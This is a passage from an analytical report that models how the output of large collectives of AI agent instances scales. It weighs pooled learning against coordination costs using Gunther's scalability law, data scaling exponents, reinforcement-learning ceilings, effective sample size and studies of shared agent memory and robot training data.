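Ten instances finish in 10.9 hours and 32 instances in about 6.2. A hundred instances need 10.9 hours again, because each has only one hour of the original work left but spends 9.9 hours with the others. Gunther compares this effect to Brooks's law. In this example k is 0.001. Whenever k is above zero, output reaches a peak at

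N = √((1 − c)/k)

and falls if the group grows any further.

Engineers estimate c and k by measuring output at half a dozen or more sizes and fitting the formula to the results. According to Gunther, the two values indicate whether queuing or inconsistency limits a system, but not what to repair. Hamann and Reina (2020), in *Scalability in Computing and Robotics*, object that the law matches observed curves without explaining the behaviour behind them. Gunther derived the law from a model of broken machines waiting for a repairman, but they point out that this derivation already assumes repair times grow nonlinearly with the number of machines. They also note that the squared term fits a system in which every unit interacts with all the others, or with a constant fraction of them. A company that divides its instances into small teams may not work this way.

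### Adding pooled learning

The learning elasticity g is the percentage by which each instance's productivity rises when the collective that pools its experience grows by 1%. If g is constant, each instance in a collective of N is N^g times as productive as one that learns alone. With a g of 0.1, that makes each of ten instances 26% more productive, and each of 10,000 about 2.5 times as productive. Multiplying Gunther's formula by this factor gives

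output = N^g × N / (1 + c(N − 1) + kN(N − 1))

This combination is an illustration made for this report, not a published result. The values of c, k and g below were chosen for easy arithmetic.

The learning factor has the same form as the data term in Jones and Tonetti's model of nonrival data. Hamann and Reina describe a similar factor in a formula for the performance of robot swarms. In their formula, N raised to a positive power represents the potential for collaboration, and a second factor, which shrinks exponentially as N grows, represents interference between the robots. Performance eventually falls as N grows, because exponential decline outpaces any power of N.

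The combined formula gives a very small collective of N instances more than N times the output of one. Two instances with a c of 0.01 and a g of 0.1 produce about 2.12 times as much as one. Computer scientists have long argued about whether such gains are real. Hamann and Reina think they can occur when each new unit brings more than one resource, as when a processor comes with its own fast memory. An AI instance that learns also brings two resources, labour and experience.

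The table gives output for larger collectives, with c at 0.01 throughout.

| Instances | k = 0, no learning | k = 0, g = 0.1 | k = 0.000001, no learning | k = 0.000001, g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| 100 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 182 | 83 | 166 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 249 | 50 | 125 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 316 | 9 | 29 |

With contention cost only, the denominator of the formula is close to cN when N is large, so output is close to N^g/c. Output can't pass 100 without learning, but pooled learning removes that ceiling, and 10,000 instances produce about 249 instead of 99. Pooled learning wins in this case, but going from 1,000 instances to 10,000 adds only 67 to the output, and each of the 10,000 produces about 2.5% of what it would produce alone. A company with almost free computing power might still want the extra output, but one that pays for every instance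 would stop adding them much earlier.

With a pairwise cost, the denominator is close to kN² when N is large, so output is close to N^(g−1)/k. Pooled learning raises peak output and moves the peak to a larger size, but if g is below one, output still falls after the peak, however small k is. When k is 0.000001, pooling moves the best size from about 995 instances to about 1,790 and raises peak output from about 83 to about 171. Almost all of this gain comes from better skill rather than larger size. A collective of 995 that pools its lessons produces 166, and the next 795 instances add only 5.

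The result is very sensitive to g. When g is 0.5, the best size is about 10,300 instances. When g is 1, output never peaks and keeps rising towards 1/k, or one million. But setting g to 1 is a demanding assumption, which the argument for a gain proportional to N² also requires.

### Overhead in an ideal hierarchy

Coordination doesn't have to involve every pair. If each supervisor has ten subordinates, a thousand workers need three layers of supervisors and a million need six. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of N, and the supervisors themselves add only about one instance for every nine workers. Suppose that for every hour of work, each worker spends h hours per layer on reports and instructions. Leaving the supervisors out, output per worker is then

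N^g / (1 + h log₁₀ N)

Any positive power of N eventually outgrows log N, so pooled learning eventually outweighs coordination cost for any positive g. This holds even per instance, which is a much stronger result than in the case with contention cost.

How soon this happens depends on h. With a g of 0.1 and six minutes of overhead per layer, instances are more productive together than alone from the start. With 30 minutes per layer, an instance in a collective of 100 produces 79% of what it would alone, and the collective must grow to about 1.1 million instances before each one produces as much as it would alone.

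Economists have studied whether real hierarchies can come close to this ideal. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) modelled managers as information processors with limited capacity, and measured efficiency by the number of processors and the delay before a decision takes effect. Van Zandt, in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, found that delegating decisions within a hierarchy lets it grow larger, but only up to a limit. Delays accumulate, and in a large enough organisation the top office's work is worth less than the office costs to run.

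In the AI system described in *Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* (2025), total communication among n agents typically grew in proportion to n log n, or log n per agent. Coordination took less than 10% of computing time with up to 500 agents. Beyond that, the rounds in which agents had to reach consensus began to dominate, and some deadlocks needed human intervention.

### Loosely and tightly coupled work

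A third position is that the answer depends on how tightly the work is coupled. Work is tightly coupled if what one instance does often constrains what the others can do, and loosely coupled if each instance can work independently. Becker and Murphy's *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992) is an economic precedent, since it makes specialisation depend on general knowledge as well as on coordination cost.

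The model makes this position exact once the number of instances that share lessons is separated from the number that have to coordinate. If M instances pool their lessons but each works in a group of n,

output per instance = M^g / (1 + c(n − 1) + kn(n − 1))

A fleet of driverless cars has a very large M and an n close to one. The cars can all learn from one car's encounter with a cyclist, but a car in Phoenix doesn't need to agree with a car in Austin on anything. If a million cars pool their lessons and g is 0.1, each performs about four times as well as a car that learned alone, with almost no coordination cost. In a joint operation, by contrast, n can be as large as M. If a bank uses a thousand instances to move all its accounts to new software in one weekend, any change by one instance can break the work of another.

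Many cases lie in between, and how a company organises its instances can matter more than pooled learning. With the earlier values of c and k, a thousand instances that all coordinate with one another produce 166 times as much as one. If the company can split them into ten independent teams of 100, each with its own copy of whatever its members queue for, and all the teams still pool their lessons, output rises to about 998 times that of one instance. If each team keeps its lessons to itself, the figure is about 793.

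The outcome therefore depends on whether the company can divide the work like this, which varies by application. In Gunther's list, searching text in parallel and answering read-only queries involve neither cost, while taking online reservations and updating database records involve both. Coupling also depends partly on design. Gunther writes in the Web Performance Calendar that many distributed systems are designed to avoid situations in which separate copies of data have to agree. A defender of pooled learning can cite this as a reason to expect companies to redesign their work. A sceptic can answer that the last seat on a flight can go to only one passenger, however the booking system is designed.

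Experiments on coordination cost among AI agents support the conditional position. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. In financial analysis, agents could separately study regulatory news, company filings and operations while a lead agent combined their findings. The best team design raised the average success rate by 80.8% relative to a single agent. In Minecraft planning tasks, every team design lowered the success rate, by 39% to 70%. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, though only the crafting needed an agent.

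Financial analysis and planning scored 0.41 and 0.42 on the researchers' zero-to-one scale of complexity, so difficulty doesn't explain the contrast. The researchers attribute the opposite results to whether an agent could do its part without waiting for another's. Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about large collectives. The researchers gave a team the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member of a larger team had less. They also compared ways to organise a task and didn't measure the benefit of pooling lessons from many tasks. The results are therefore evidence about the denominator of the formula but not about g.

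### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes that g stays constant as the collective grows. Farboodi and Veldkamp's work on data gives a reason to doubt this, because forecasts can't become better than perfect. Suppose pooled lessons can at most double an instance's productivity. With a g of 0.1, a collective reaches that limit at 1,024 instances. With only contention cost, output then levels off at 200 instead of continuing to grow. The result for ideal hierarchies changes even more, because overhead per instance keeps rising with every new layer while productivity stays fixed, so coordination cost eventually wins per instance. The claim that any positive g wins in the end therefore holds only if useful lessons never run out.

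A more serious problem with treating productivity as a single number is that the formula then applies any gain to every part of an instance's job, including the time it spends in a queue. Learning to read a customer's letter faster doesn't make the account system any faster. If the instances at the bank learn to do the other 99 minutes of each request 2.5 times as fast, 10,000 of them still produce about 100 times as much as one, not the 249 times that the formula gives. Learning can raise output beyond this limit only if it makes each finished request more valuable or reduces the use of the shared resource. For example, an instance might learn to make one change to an account where it used to make three.

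The model also describes a single moment, while experience accumulates over time. A collective of 1,000 instances has as much experience after ten days as a collective of 10,000 has after one. If lessons stayed true forever, the smaller collective could reach any given level of skill by waiting, and would avoid the larger one's coordination cost. If every lesson expires after a month, the smaller collective can never have more than a month's worth of useful experience, so it can't catch up. A large pool is therefore more valuable relative to a small one when lessons expire.

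But change also makes a large organisation harder to run. In *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, Van Zandt and Radner (1999) weigh the advantage of sharing information in a large organisation against the delay in processing it, which keeps recent news out of decisions. They think returns to scale need not fall, since organisations can adapt their decision rules to the delay. Van Zandt's later model of hierarchies is less favourable to size, because the best hierarchy becomes smaller as its environment changes faster.

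Finally, the model assumes that pooling doesn't increase c or k. But agents can end up queuing for a shared memory, and checking lessons takes work. Suppose pooling doubles contention, c, from 0.01 to 0.02, while k stays at 0.000001 and g at 0.1. Peak output falls from 171 to about 96, not much above the 83 that the collective could have reached without pooling. Doubling k instead, through extra work for each pair of agents, does far less harm in this example, lowering peak output only to about 154.

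### What researchers would have to measure

To decide which side is right about a particular kind of work, researchers would have to measure:

- the learning elasticity g, for which studies of how a model's error falls with more data provide a starting point, and how fast g shrinks as the collective grows;
- how much the instances' experience overlaps;
- how quickly a training program can turn experience gathered in parallel into better performance;
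- how often lessons from one task make performance on another worse;
- how much the sharing and checking of lessons add to c and k;
- the values of c and k in teams of AI agents, which Kim and colleagues tested only up to nine agents;
- how long lessons stay useful, especially against opponents who change their behaviour in response.

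## What one more instance's experience is worth

To estimate the learning elasticity g, researchers can start from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's error falls as its training data grows:

error = floor + constant × D^(−a)

D is the amount of pooled data. The floor is the error that would remain no matter how much data the model had, for example because customers sometimes give a bank wrong information. The rest of the error is reducible, and the scaling exponent a determines how fast it falls as D grows. If a is 0.1, ten times the data cuts reducible error by about 21%, and halving that error takes about 1,000 times the data. If a is 0.3, ten times the data cuts it by about 50%.

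### How the value of an extra instance shrinks

If every instance contributes the same amount of data, D grows in proportion to the number of instances, N. The slope of the formula then gives the value of one more:

error removed by one more instance ≈ a × reducible error / N

The value of one more instance's experience shrinks as the collective grows, because the newcomer adds a smaller share of the data and less reducible error is left to remove. Suppose an instance that learns alone gets 12% of a bank's requests wrong, and more experience can't bring that rate below 2%.

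| Instances | Error, a = 0.1 | Removed by one more (points) | Error, a = 0.3 | Removed by one more (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9% | 0.075 | 7.0% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 8.3% | 0.0063 | 4.5% | 0.0075 |
| 1,000 | 7.0% | 0.0005 | 3.3% | 0.0004 |
| 10,000 | 6.0% | 0.00004 | 2.6% | 0.00002 |

A higher exponent improves the collective at every size, but at 1,000 instances it slightly reduces the value of adding another, because the earlier instances have already removed most of the reducible error.

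These tiny numbers understate what the newcomer contributes, since every instance uses its lessons. If each instance handles 100 requests a day and a is 0.1, the number of errors the newcomer's experience prevents across the collective declines slowly, from about 0.75 a day for the eleventh instance to about 0.5 for the 1,001st. The time spent coordinating with the newcomer grows much faster. At one second a day per pair, the eleventh instance adds ten seconds a day and the 1,001st adds about 17 minutes.

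Two assumptions in the calculation favor pooled learning. The first is that each instance's experience is new, although instances often meet the same cases. The second is that all the useful data comes from the instances. If half of it comes from elsewhere, such as the text the model was first trained on, 1% more instances means only 0.5% more data.

### Exponents measured on text and other data

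In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text and found a data exponent of about 0.095. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated it at about 0.28 in the study known as Chinchilla. According to *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), they varied model size and data together, training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 billion to 400 billion tokens.

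Part of the gap between the two figures may come from the floor, which Kaplan's formula left out. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn that omitting it can make an exponent look less than half its true size. With the floor included, they estimated an exponent of about 0.5 for small language models. They also trained models to predict random walks on a network of 8,000 points. Those models reached about 0.75, while counting how often each step occurs would give an exponent of 1. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.57 for a model trained on biological cells, based on 22 combinations of model size and data.

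So a could plausibly range from 0.1 to above 0.5, depending on the material and on how researchers fit the curve. All these studies measure loss, which for text is how badly the model predicts the next token, so a 20% cut in reducible loss need not mean 20% fewer mistakes at work.

In the Chinchilla formula, one part of a model's error falls with more data and another falls only with a larger model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the two parts have roughly equal exponents, so the most efficient way to train on ten times the data is to make the model about ten times larger as well. Every instance of a larger model takes more compute to run. A collective that keeps its model small avoids using that extra compute, but its error levels off at a higher value as its data grows.

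The kind of data a collective adds also matters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared ways of choosing training documents, using more than 500 models. Choosing documents that resembled the test tasks matched the performance of a strong existing method with less than half the computing. This favours pooled learning among instances that do the same job, since their records closely resemble the work they will do next.

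### Gains that level off in reinforcement learning

Agents that learn from their own work mostly do so through reinforcement learning, so its scaling laws are more relevant than those for text. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights on about 50,000 maths problems. A model's error rate on test problems fell as a power of the amount of training data. Larger models had higher exponents, but the advantage of size shrank beyond 32 billion weights.

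Tan and colleagues then kept the total amount of training the same and varied how many different problems it contained. Going through one twenty-fifth of the problems 25 times worked about as well as seeing every problem once. The models didn't clearly start to fit the particular problems at the expense of new ones until 100 repetitions. This suggests that a much smaller collective could learn about as much as a large one by practising longer on its own cases. The result may not carry over to work that keeps producing new kinds of problem. For example, a bank's instances can't learn about a rule that changed this morning by practising on last year's disputes.

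Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve with an explicit ceiling:

success rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used for training, C_mid is the amount that produces half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B was about 2 for their best method. At that value, a tenfold increase in C from C_mid takes the model from 50% to 99% of the possible gain, and further compute can add only the last 1%. Near the ceiling, the curve behaves like the power law above with an exponent of B. An exponent of 2 is far higher than any measured on text, but the failure rate also has a high floor. Their best method had a ceiling of 61% in one comparison, so the model would still fail on 39% of the problems however long it trained.

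Khatri and colleagues mainly varied the amount of computing, by going repeatedly through the same set of about 53,000 maths problems, so their ceiling isn't a limit on what new experience could teach. Larger batches of problems, longer answers and a larger model all raised the ceiling, and in one test more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%.

A company may not be able to tell that its gains are nearing a ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one model on maths and another on maths and code. After 200 training steps, a curve that levels off and one that adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in computing often fitted the results almost equally well. By 350 steps, the maths model remained closer to the steady curve, while the maths-and-code model had levelled off. Shen, Li and colleagues,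 in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), could not identify a ceiling with the computing they had, so they fitted only the part of the curve before it levels off. An estimate of g from a young collective could likewise describe gains that are about to stop.

### Amazon's forecasts and the difference between size and time

A company can get more experience by running more instances or by waiting, and a single quantity D treats the two as interchangeable. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, separated them in a study of Amazon's sales forecasts. They looked at how accuracy changed with the number of products in the pool and with the number of periods for which a product had been on sale. Statistical theory suggested that the relative error would shrink in proportion to

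1/√(products) + 1/√(periods)

With 100 products and 25 weeks of sales, this sum is 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.3. Four times as many products would lower it to 0.25, and four times as many weeks would lower it to 0.2. In the actual forecasts, longer histories did improve accuracy, but adding products made almost no difference.

One possible reason is that pooling across products never helped much, because a toaster's future sales can be predicted well from its own past sales but hardly at all from the sales of garden hoses. Another is that pooling helped while the pool was small, but Amazon already had so many products that it had used up the benefit. With 10,000 products, the first term is only 0.01, so there is little left to gain.

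The size of an AI collective is like the number of products, because a larger collective has more streams of experience over the same period. Its age is like the length of the sales history. Some lessons take time no matter how large the collective is. If a payment dispute takes two months to resolve, a bank with a million instances still has to wait two months to learn whether a new way of opening disputes works. A company's growth record is also hard to interpret, because its collective gets older as it grows. If its agents improve while their number grows from 1,000 to 10,000 over a year, some of the improvement may come from the extra year.

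The analogy probably underestimates how much instances with the same job can learn by pooling their experience, because they have more in common than toasters and garden hoses do. But it is still a good reason not to assume that running ten times as many instances can replace waiting ten times as long.

### When the remaining errors are rare cases

As a collective learns the common cases, rare ones make up more of its remaining errors. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) argues that ordinary training becomes very slow at this stage. Its main example is learning to drive from recordings of human drivers.

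Many traffic situations allow several safe actions, but a recording shows only the one that the driver took. Suppose passing an obstacle on the left and on the right are equally good. A model that already knows this still gets pushed towards the left by one recording and towards the right by the next. These pushes cancel out on average, but they leave random noise in the weights that grows with the square root of the number of training examples, T. A rare hazard with probability p appears about pT times, and each appearance pushes the weights in a consistent direction. The ratio of useful signal to noise is then roughly

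p × √(T × d)

where d is the number of dimensions of the input. To keep this ratio the same for a hazard that is ten times rarer, the model needs 100 times as many examples.

The scaling exponent then depends on how common rare cases are overall. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the probability of the i-th most common case is proportional to i^(−β), which gives

a = (β − 1) / (2β)

When β is 2, a is 0.25, and when β is 1.25, meaning rare cases make up more of the driving, a is 0.1. As β approaches 1, a approaches zero.

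The derivation covers a network with a single hidden layer that trains on cases as often as they occur. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deep networks do even worse, but they don't prove it. A company can also pick out rare cases and train on them more often, which should reduce the noise problem considerably. But some car has to meet each hazard first, and a larger fleet is likely to meet it sooner. A hazard that one car would meet once in a thousand years comes up nearly three times a day in a fleet of a million.

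Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also have a commercial interest in the conclusion, because their company, Mobileye, sells a rival to driving systems that rely on simply collecting more data. They support their case by attributing an exponent below 0.1 to the Chinchilla study, although its estimate for data was 0.28. Cutting reducible error to a hundredth of its size takes 10^20 times the data at an exponent of 0.1 and about 14 million times at 0.28, which is still out of reach for a company that can only add more instances.

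### Small cuts in error on long tasks

In the bank example with an a of 0.1, pooling among a thousand instances cuts the error rate from 12% to 7%. Each instance then completes only about 6% more requests correctly than it would alone, so g is about 0.008. If mistakes take a lot of work to repair, g is larger, but for short and simple requests it can easily be far below a.

The main counterpoint to these diminishing returns is that small cuts in error matter much more on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. With an error rate of 1% per step, an instance succeeds 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the time. Lowering the error rate to 0.8% raises success to about 45%. With a = 0.1, a collective would need to grow about tenfold to lower the error rate that much, and each instance would then complete about 22% more tasks. On a task with a single step, the same cut would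 raise success only from 99% to 99.2%.

This is a big improvement, but it still makes g only about 0.09, slightly less than a. The reason is that success on a long task is roughly e^(−steps × error per step). A 1% larger collective has a% less reducible error, so

g ≈ a × steps × reducible error per step

The product of the last two factors is the number of avoidable mistakes an instance can expect to make in one task, so g is larger than a only when that number is above about one. On a task with 300 steps and an error rate of 1%, all of it reducible, an instance can expect three mistakes, and g starts at about 0.3 when a is 0.1. Growing the collective tenfold then raises success from about 5% to 9%.

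The advantage lasts until the expected number of mistakes falls from three to one. This takes about 59,000 times as many instances when a is 0.1 and about 39 times as many when a is 0.3, so slower learning prolongs the advantage. But an instance that averages at least one mistake per task succeeds at most about 37% of the time, so g exceeds a only while the collective fails most of its tasks. Such a collective can still be useful where failures are easy to detect, as with a mathematical proof that a program can check. A bank would be less willing to let agents with that failure rate move customers' money.

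The company could also keep moving to longer tasks as its agents improve. Lowering the error rate per step from 1% to 0.8% raises the length of task that an instance completes half the time from about 69 steps to 86. If the error rate has no floor, this length grows in proportion to N^a. The elasticity would then exceed a only if longer tasks were worth more per step. For example, a finished piece of software may be worth far more than the same number of separate edits.

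The reply is weaker if the error rate has a floor. If half of the 1% error per step is irreducible, g is half as large, and success on the 300-step task can never rise above about 22%. The calculation also assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. An agent that corrects most of its own errors has fewer fatal ones, so it already succeeds more often and gains less from further cuts in its error rate.

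### How a company could measure g

To measure g for deployed agents, a company would have to vary the number of instances that contribute experience and keep everything else the same. It could take one month's records from 10,000 instances and train separate copies of the same starting model on the records of 100 random instances, 1,000 random instances, and all 10,000, so it wouldn't need to run collectives of different sizes. Every copy should have the same computing budget, with the option to stop early if more training makes it worse. Otherwise the copy with the most data would also get the most training, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest that training alone could explain much of its lead.

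The company would then give all three copies the same new jobs, of several lengths, and measure how much useful work each finishes per hour. If g is 0.1, the copy trained on records from all 10,000 instances should finish about 58% more than the copy trained on records from 100. If g is 0.02, it should finish only about 10% more. If the gain from 1,000 to 10,000 is smaller than the gain from 100 to 1,000, then g falls as the collective grows. Comparing ten months of records from 1,000 instances with one month from 10,000 would separate the effect of size from that of time.

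Khatri and colleagues leave to future work how reinforcement learning scales with training data and with agents that interact with their surroundings. Old records alone aren't enough to find out, because a better model would have acted differently and met different cases. The company would have to put the three copies to work, collect new experience from each, and train them again for several rounds.

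## Redundant and diverse experience

Instances with the same weights, software and customers often learn the same things, which makes the learning elasticity g harder to estimate. A thousand streams of their experience therefore carry less than a thousand times the information of one. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as a larger set of overlapping ones.

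### A ceiling on overlapping observations

Suppose a bank introduces a new payment form and wants to know how many customers give up on it. Each of N instances reports the rate among its own customers that day. A report can be off for reasons of its own, such as a few impatient customers, or for reasons that affect every instance, such as a slow card network. The correlation r between instances is the shared fraction of this error, measured as variance. If a single report has a variance of 1, averaging N reports leaves

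remaining variance = r + (1 − r)/N

because averaging shrinks the private errors but not the shared one. Independent reports would leave 1/N, so the N overlapping reports are worth

effective sample size = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

However large N becomes, this number can't exceed 1/r.

| Instances | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 9.9 |
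| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10 |

When r is 0.01, a thousand instances count as about 91 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above 100. At a thousand instances, adding 1% more increases the effective sample size by only 0.09%. If 1% more independent data would raise productivity by 0.1%, then 1% more instances would raise it by about 0.009%, so g is about 0.009 instead of 0.1.

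As with Amazon's forecasts, a collective can gain more from collecting reports over more days than from adding instances. If the shared disturbance changes from day to day, ten days of reports from 1,000 instances count as about 910 independent reports, while one day of reports from 10,000 instances counts as 99.

A collective has no single r, because the overlap depends on the question. A slow card network distorts every instance's estimate of how many customers give up, but it barely affects what the instances learn about how customers word their complaints.

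### Events that one car almost never meets

The ceiling on averages does not limit the chance that at least one car in a fleet has met a rare hazard. Road deaths in the United States occur roughly once in 100 million miles. A car that drives 12,000 miles a year would meet an event that rare about once in 8,300 years. A million such cars drive 12 billion miles a year in total, so they would meet it about 120 times a year.

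Correlation can cluster the events without lowering that expected number. If 100 of the 120 happen in one ice storm, the fleet learns a lot about that storm and less about everything else. But even one recording is much better than none, and a larger fleet encounters rarer events. An event that occurs once in 100 billion miles happens about once every eight years in a fleet of a million cars, and more than once a year in a fleet of ten million.

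Adding instances should therefore keep helping longest where the remaining mistakes come from unseen cases, and stop helping soonest on everyday work.

### When other agents' experience is new

In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of pooling depends on what an agent already has. Their system, ShareMem, gives each user's agent a private memory and access to a shared pool of procedures. They tested it on Mind2Web, a collection of tasks that people carried out on real websites. At each recorded step, the agent had to choose the right element on the page and the right action.

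The researchers divided 1,009 demonstrations among 20 simulated users and tested the agents on 252 other tasks. In the main experiment, each agent was tested on websites from which its own user had no demonstrations. Sharing raised step success by 2.35 to 4.10 points over private memory alone, depending on which of four language models ran the agents. With Qwen 3.6-27B, step success was 36.9% without memory, 43.1% with private memory and 47.2% with sharing, so private memory of other websites helped more than adding the shared pool.

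Hu and colleagues then redistributed the same demonstrations among users, so that agents using Qwen had their own experience of the tested website in 0%, 50% or 99% of tasks. The gain from sharing fell from 4.10 points to 1.30 and then to −0.13, effectively zero. The pool of 1,009 demonstrations was about 20 times as large as the average user's own set of about 50, but access to it added nothing when agents had their own experience of the site in nearly every task.

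This is the most direct evidence that pooled experience can be redundant, but an agent could read at most five stored entries for each task, which limited how much a large pool could help. Training the weights on all 1,009 demonstrations might have produced a gain even though reading five of them did not.

The benefit of sharing also depended on the quality of the pooled experience. When the researchers replaced the human demonstrations with agents' own attempts, including failed actions, sharing's lead over private memory shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. In a separate test, sharing helped more when good experience was scarce. Agents started with empty memories and could store an attempt only if enough of its steps had succeeded. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 99.9% cut the number of stored attempts in the sharing system from about 192 to 34. Agents with private memory lost 2.6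 points, while those with the pool lost almost nothing.

### Eight versions of the same lesson

Hu and colleagues also used MemoryCode, a benchmark in which an agent must remember coding instructions over many sessions. They built three pools, each from the histories of 20 simulated users. When agents could only add entries, the pools grew to between 462 and 493 entries. When a language model could also merge, rewrite and delete entries, the pools held 40, 17 and 1. Agents scored 1.2 to 6.6 points higher with the smaller pools in all three cases. With room for only five entries at a time, near-duplicates probably crowded out other advice, although the add-only version also extracted its lessons differently.

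Grouping the entries in each add-only pool by wording produced only 56 to 64 clusters, or about eight versions of each lesson. Word overlap is a crude measure, and the simulated users had similar coding tasks. Still, a company that counted entries would have overestimated how many different lessons its agents had learned by a factor of about eight.

Duplicates can also make a weak lesson look well supported. *MemCo*, a memory system by Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026), guards against this by counting repeated evidence from one episode as a single vote. It then scores each lesson by the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of how often the lesson works. With a 5% margin for error, three favourable votes out of three give a score of only 0.53, while 30 out of 30 give 0.92. But the formula assumes that the votes are independent. If the correlation between agents is 0.1, 30 votes are worth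 only about 7.7 independent ones, and the score should be closer to 0.74.

Differences between users make their experience less redundant, but they also make some of it wrong for other people. A procedure for booking a restaurant works for everyone, but other users may not want the window table that one user prefers. Hu and colleagues tested a version that also showed agents other users' preferences, labelled by owner, and told agents not to apply them. A model then judged the failed tasks in which agents had seen such preferences. It found that agents had wrongly applied another user's preference in 3.5% of these tasks on a benchmark of delivery and travel services and 3.4% on MemoryCode. With the Gemma model, the rate on MemoryCode was 10.7%. ShareMem avoids the problem by sharing only procedures and looking up preferences in the user's own memory.

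### New kitchens and repeated demonstrations

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues tested more directly whether variety matters more than volume. They used hand-held grippers to record over 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water, then ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The robots did better in new places as the number of training environments and objects grew, but extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 environment-object pairs, performance levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair.

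This may be because demonstrations from one kitchen share the same light, table and bottle, which lowers their effective sample size. If the correlation among them is 0.1, then 1,600 demonstrations from one kitchen count as about 10 independent ones. The same number spread across 32 unrelated kitchens, with 50 from each, counts as about 271.

Lin and colleagues found that data from 32 environment-object pairs was enough for about 90% success with unseen objects in new environments, on each of four tasks. Further gains seem to need much more data. For placing a computer mouse on its pad, they projected that raising the score from about 0.93 to 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, 37 times as many, but they didn't test this. Each model learned only one task.

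Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, studied robots that do many tasks. They trained a model on each of three equally large subsets of a dataset, then fine-tuned it on four household tasks. The average score was 0.46 with a random sample of the whole dataset, 0.36 with the training tasks most relevant to the four test tasks, and 0.33 with data from only a few scenes. The random sample did best even though it contained fewer examples of the skills the test required.

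Not all variety helped, though. A model trained on a single type of robot could adapt to others about as well as one trained on many types. Differences in how fast human operators moved made learning harder. Correcting for them raised the score from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as training on 2.5 times the data would have. For an AI collective, this suggests that instances should see different situations but record their work consistently.

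*π0.5* (2025) reports similar results for household robots. It compared models trained on the same number of different samples but in 3 to 104 locations. Performance on chores such as making a bed generally improved with more locations. The model trained in 104 locations did about as well in the test homes as one that had trained in those homes, but it did much worse without training data from other robots and the web.

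A dataset can contain many samples or tasks and still lack variety. *Data Assessment for Embodied Intelligence* (2025) found that a set of 435 door-opening recordings was less diverse than some smaller sets. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) warns that even hundreds of tasks may leave out kinds of contact or precision a robot will need.

Language models trained by reinforcement learning show a similar pattern. *RLVE* (2025) trained four models on nested collections of problem generators and tested them on 50 generators left out of training. Results improved as the training collection grew, even though a single generator could supply unlimited problems. Tan and colleagues' success with repeated maths problems seems to conflict with this, but their test problems were probably more like the training ones.

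### How alike language models' outputs are

When instances choose for themselves what to try, variety has to come from the models. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. The models came from different developers, so copies of one model would probably differ even less.

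Models also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree about a third of the time. When copies share mistakes, an opponent who finds one copy's weakness can use it to beat them all.

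Neither study measures r for a working collective. Two copies that describe a problem in the same words may still find different facts about it. But these results make it unlikely that r is close to zero where instances invent their own experiments, as in research.

### Making copies explore different things

A collective can deliberately vary what its members try. In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) studied agents that learn the same task at the same time and share everything they observe. They argued that such agents need to adapt to new information, stick with a plan long enough to learn from it, and try different things from one another.

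One of their test problems has ten corridors, each with an unknown prize at the end. Agents set off at different times and can't change corridors once they have chosen. In a common method, each agent optimistically picks the corridor whose prize might plausibly be largest. This works for a lone agent, which tries another corridor after a disappointing prize. But agents with the same information and the same rule all choose the same corridor until the first of them reaches the end, and by then they have learned about only one of the ten prizes.

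Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's solution, seed sampling, gives each agent a random number at the start, its seed. In a simple case, the agent estimates each prize as

guess = pooled average + seed × pooled uncertainty

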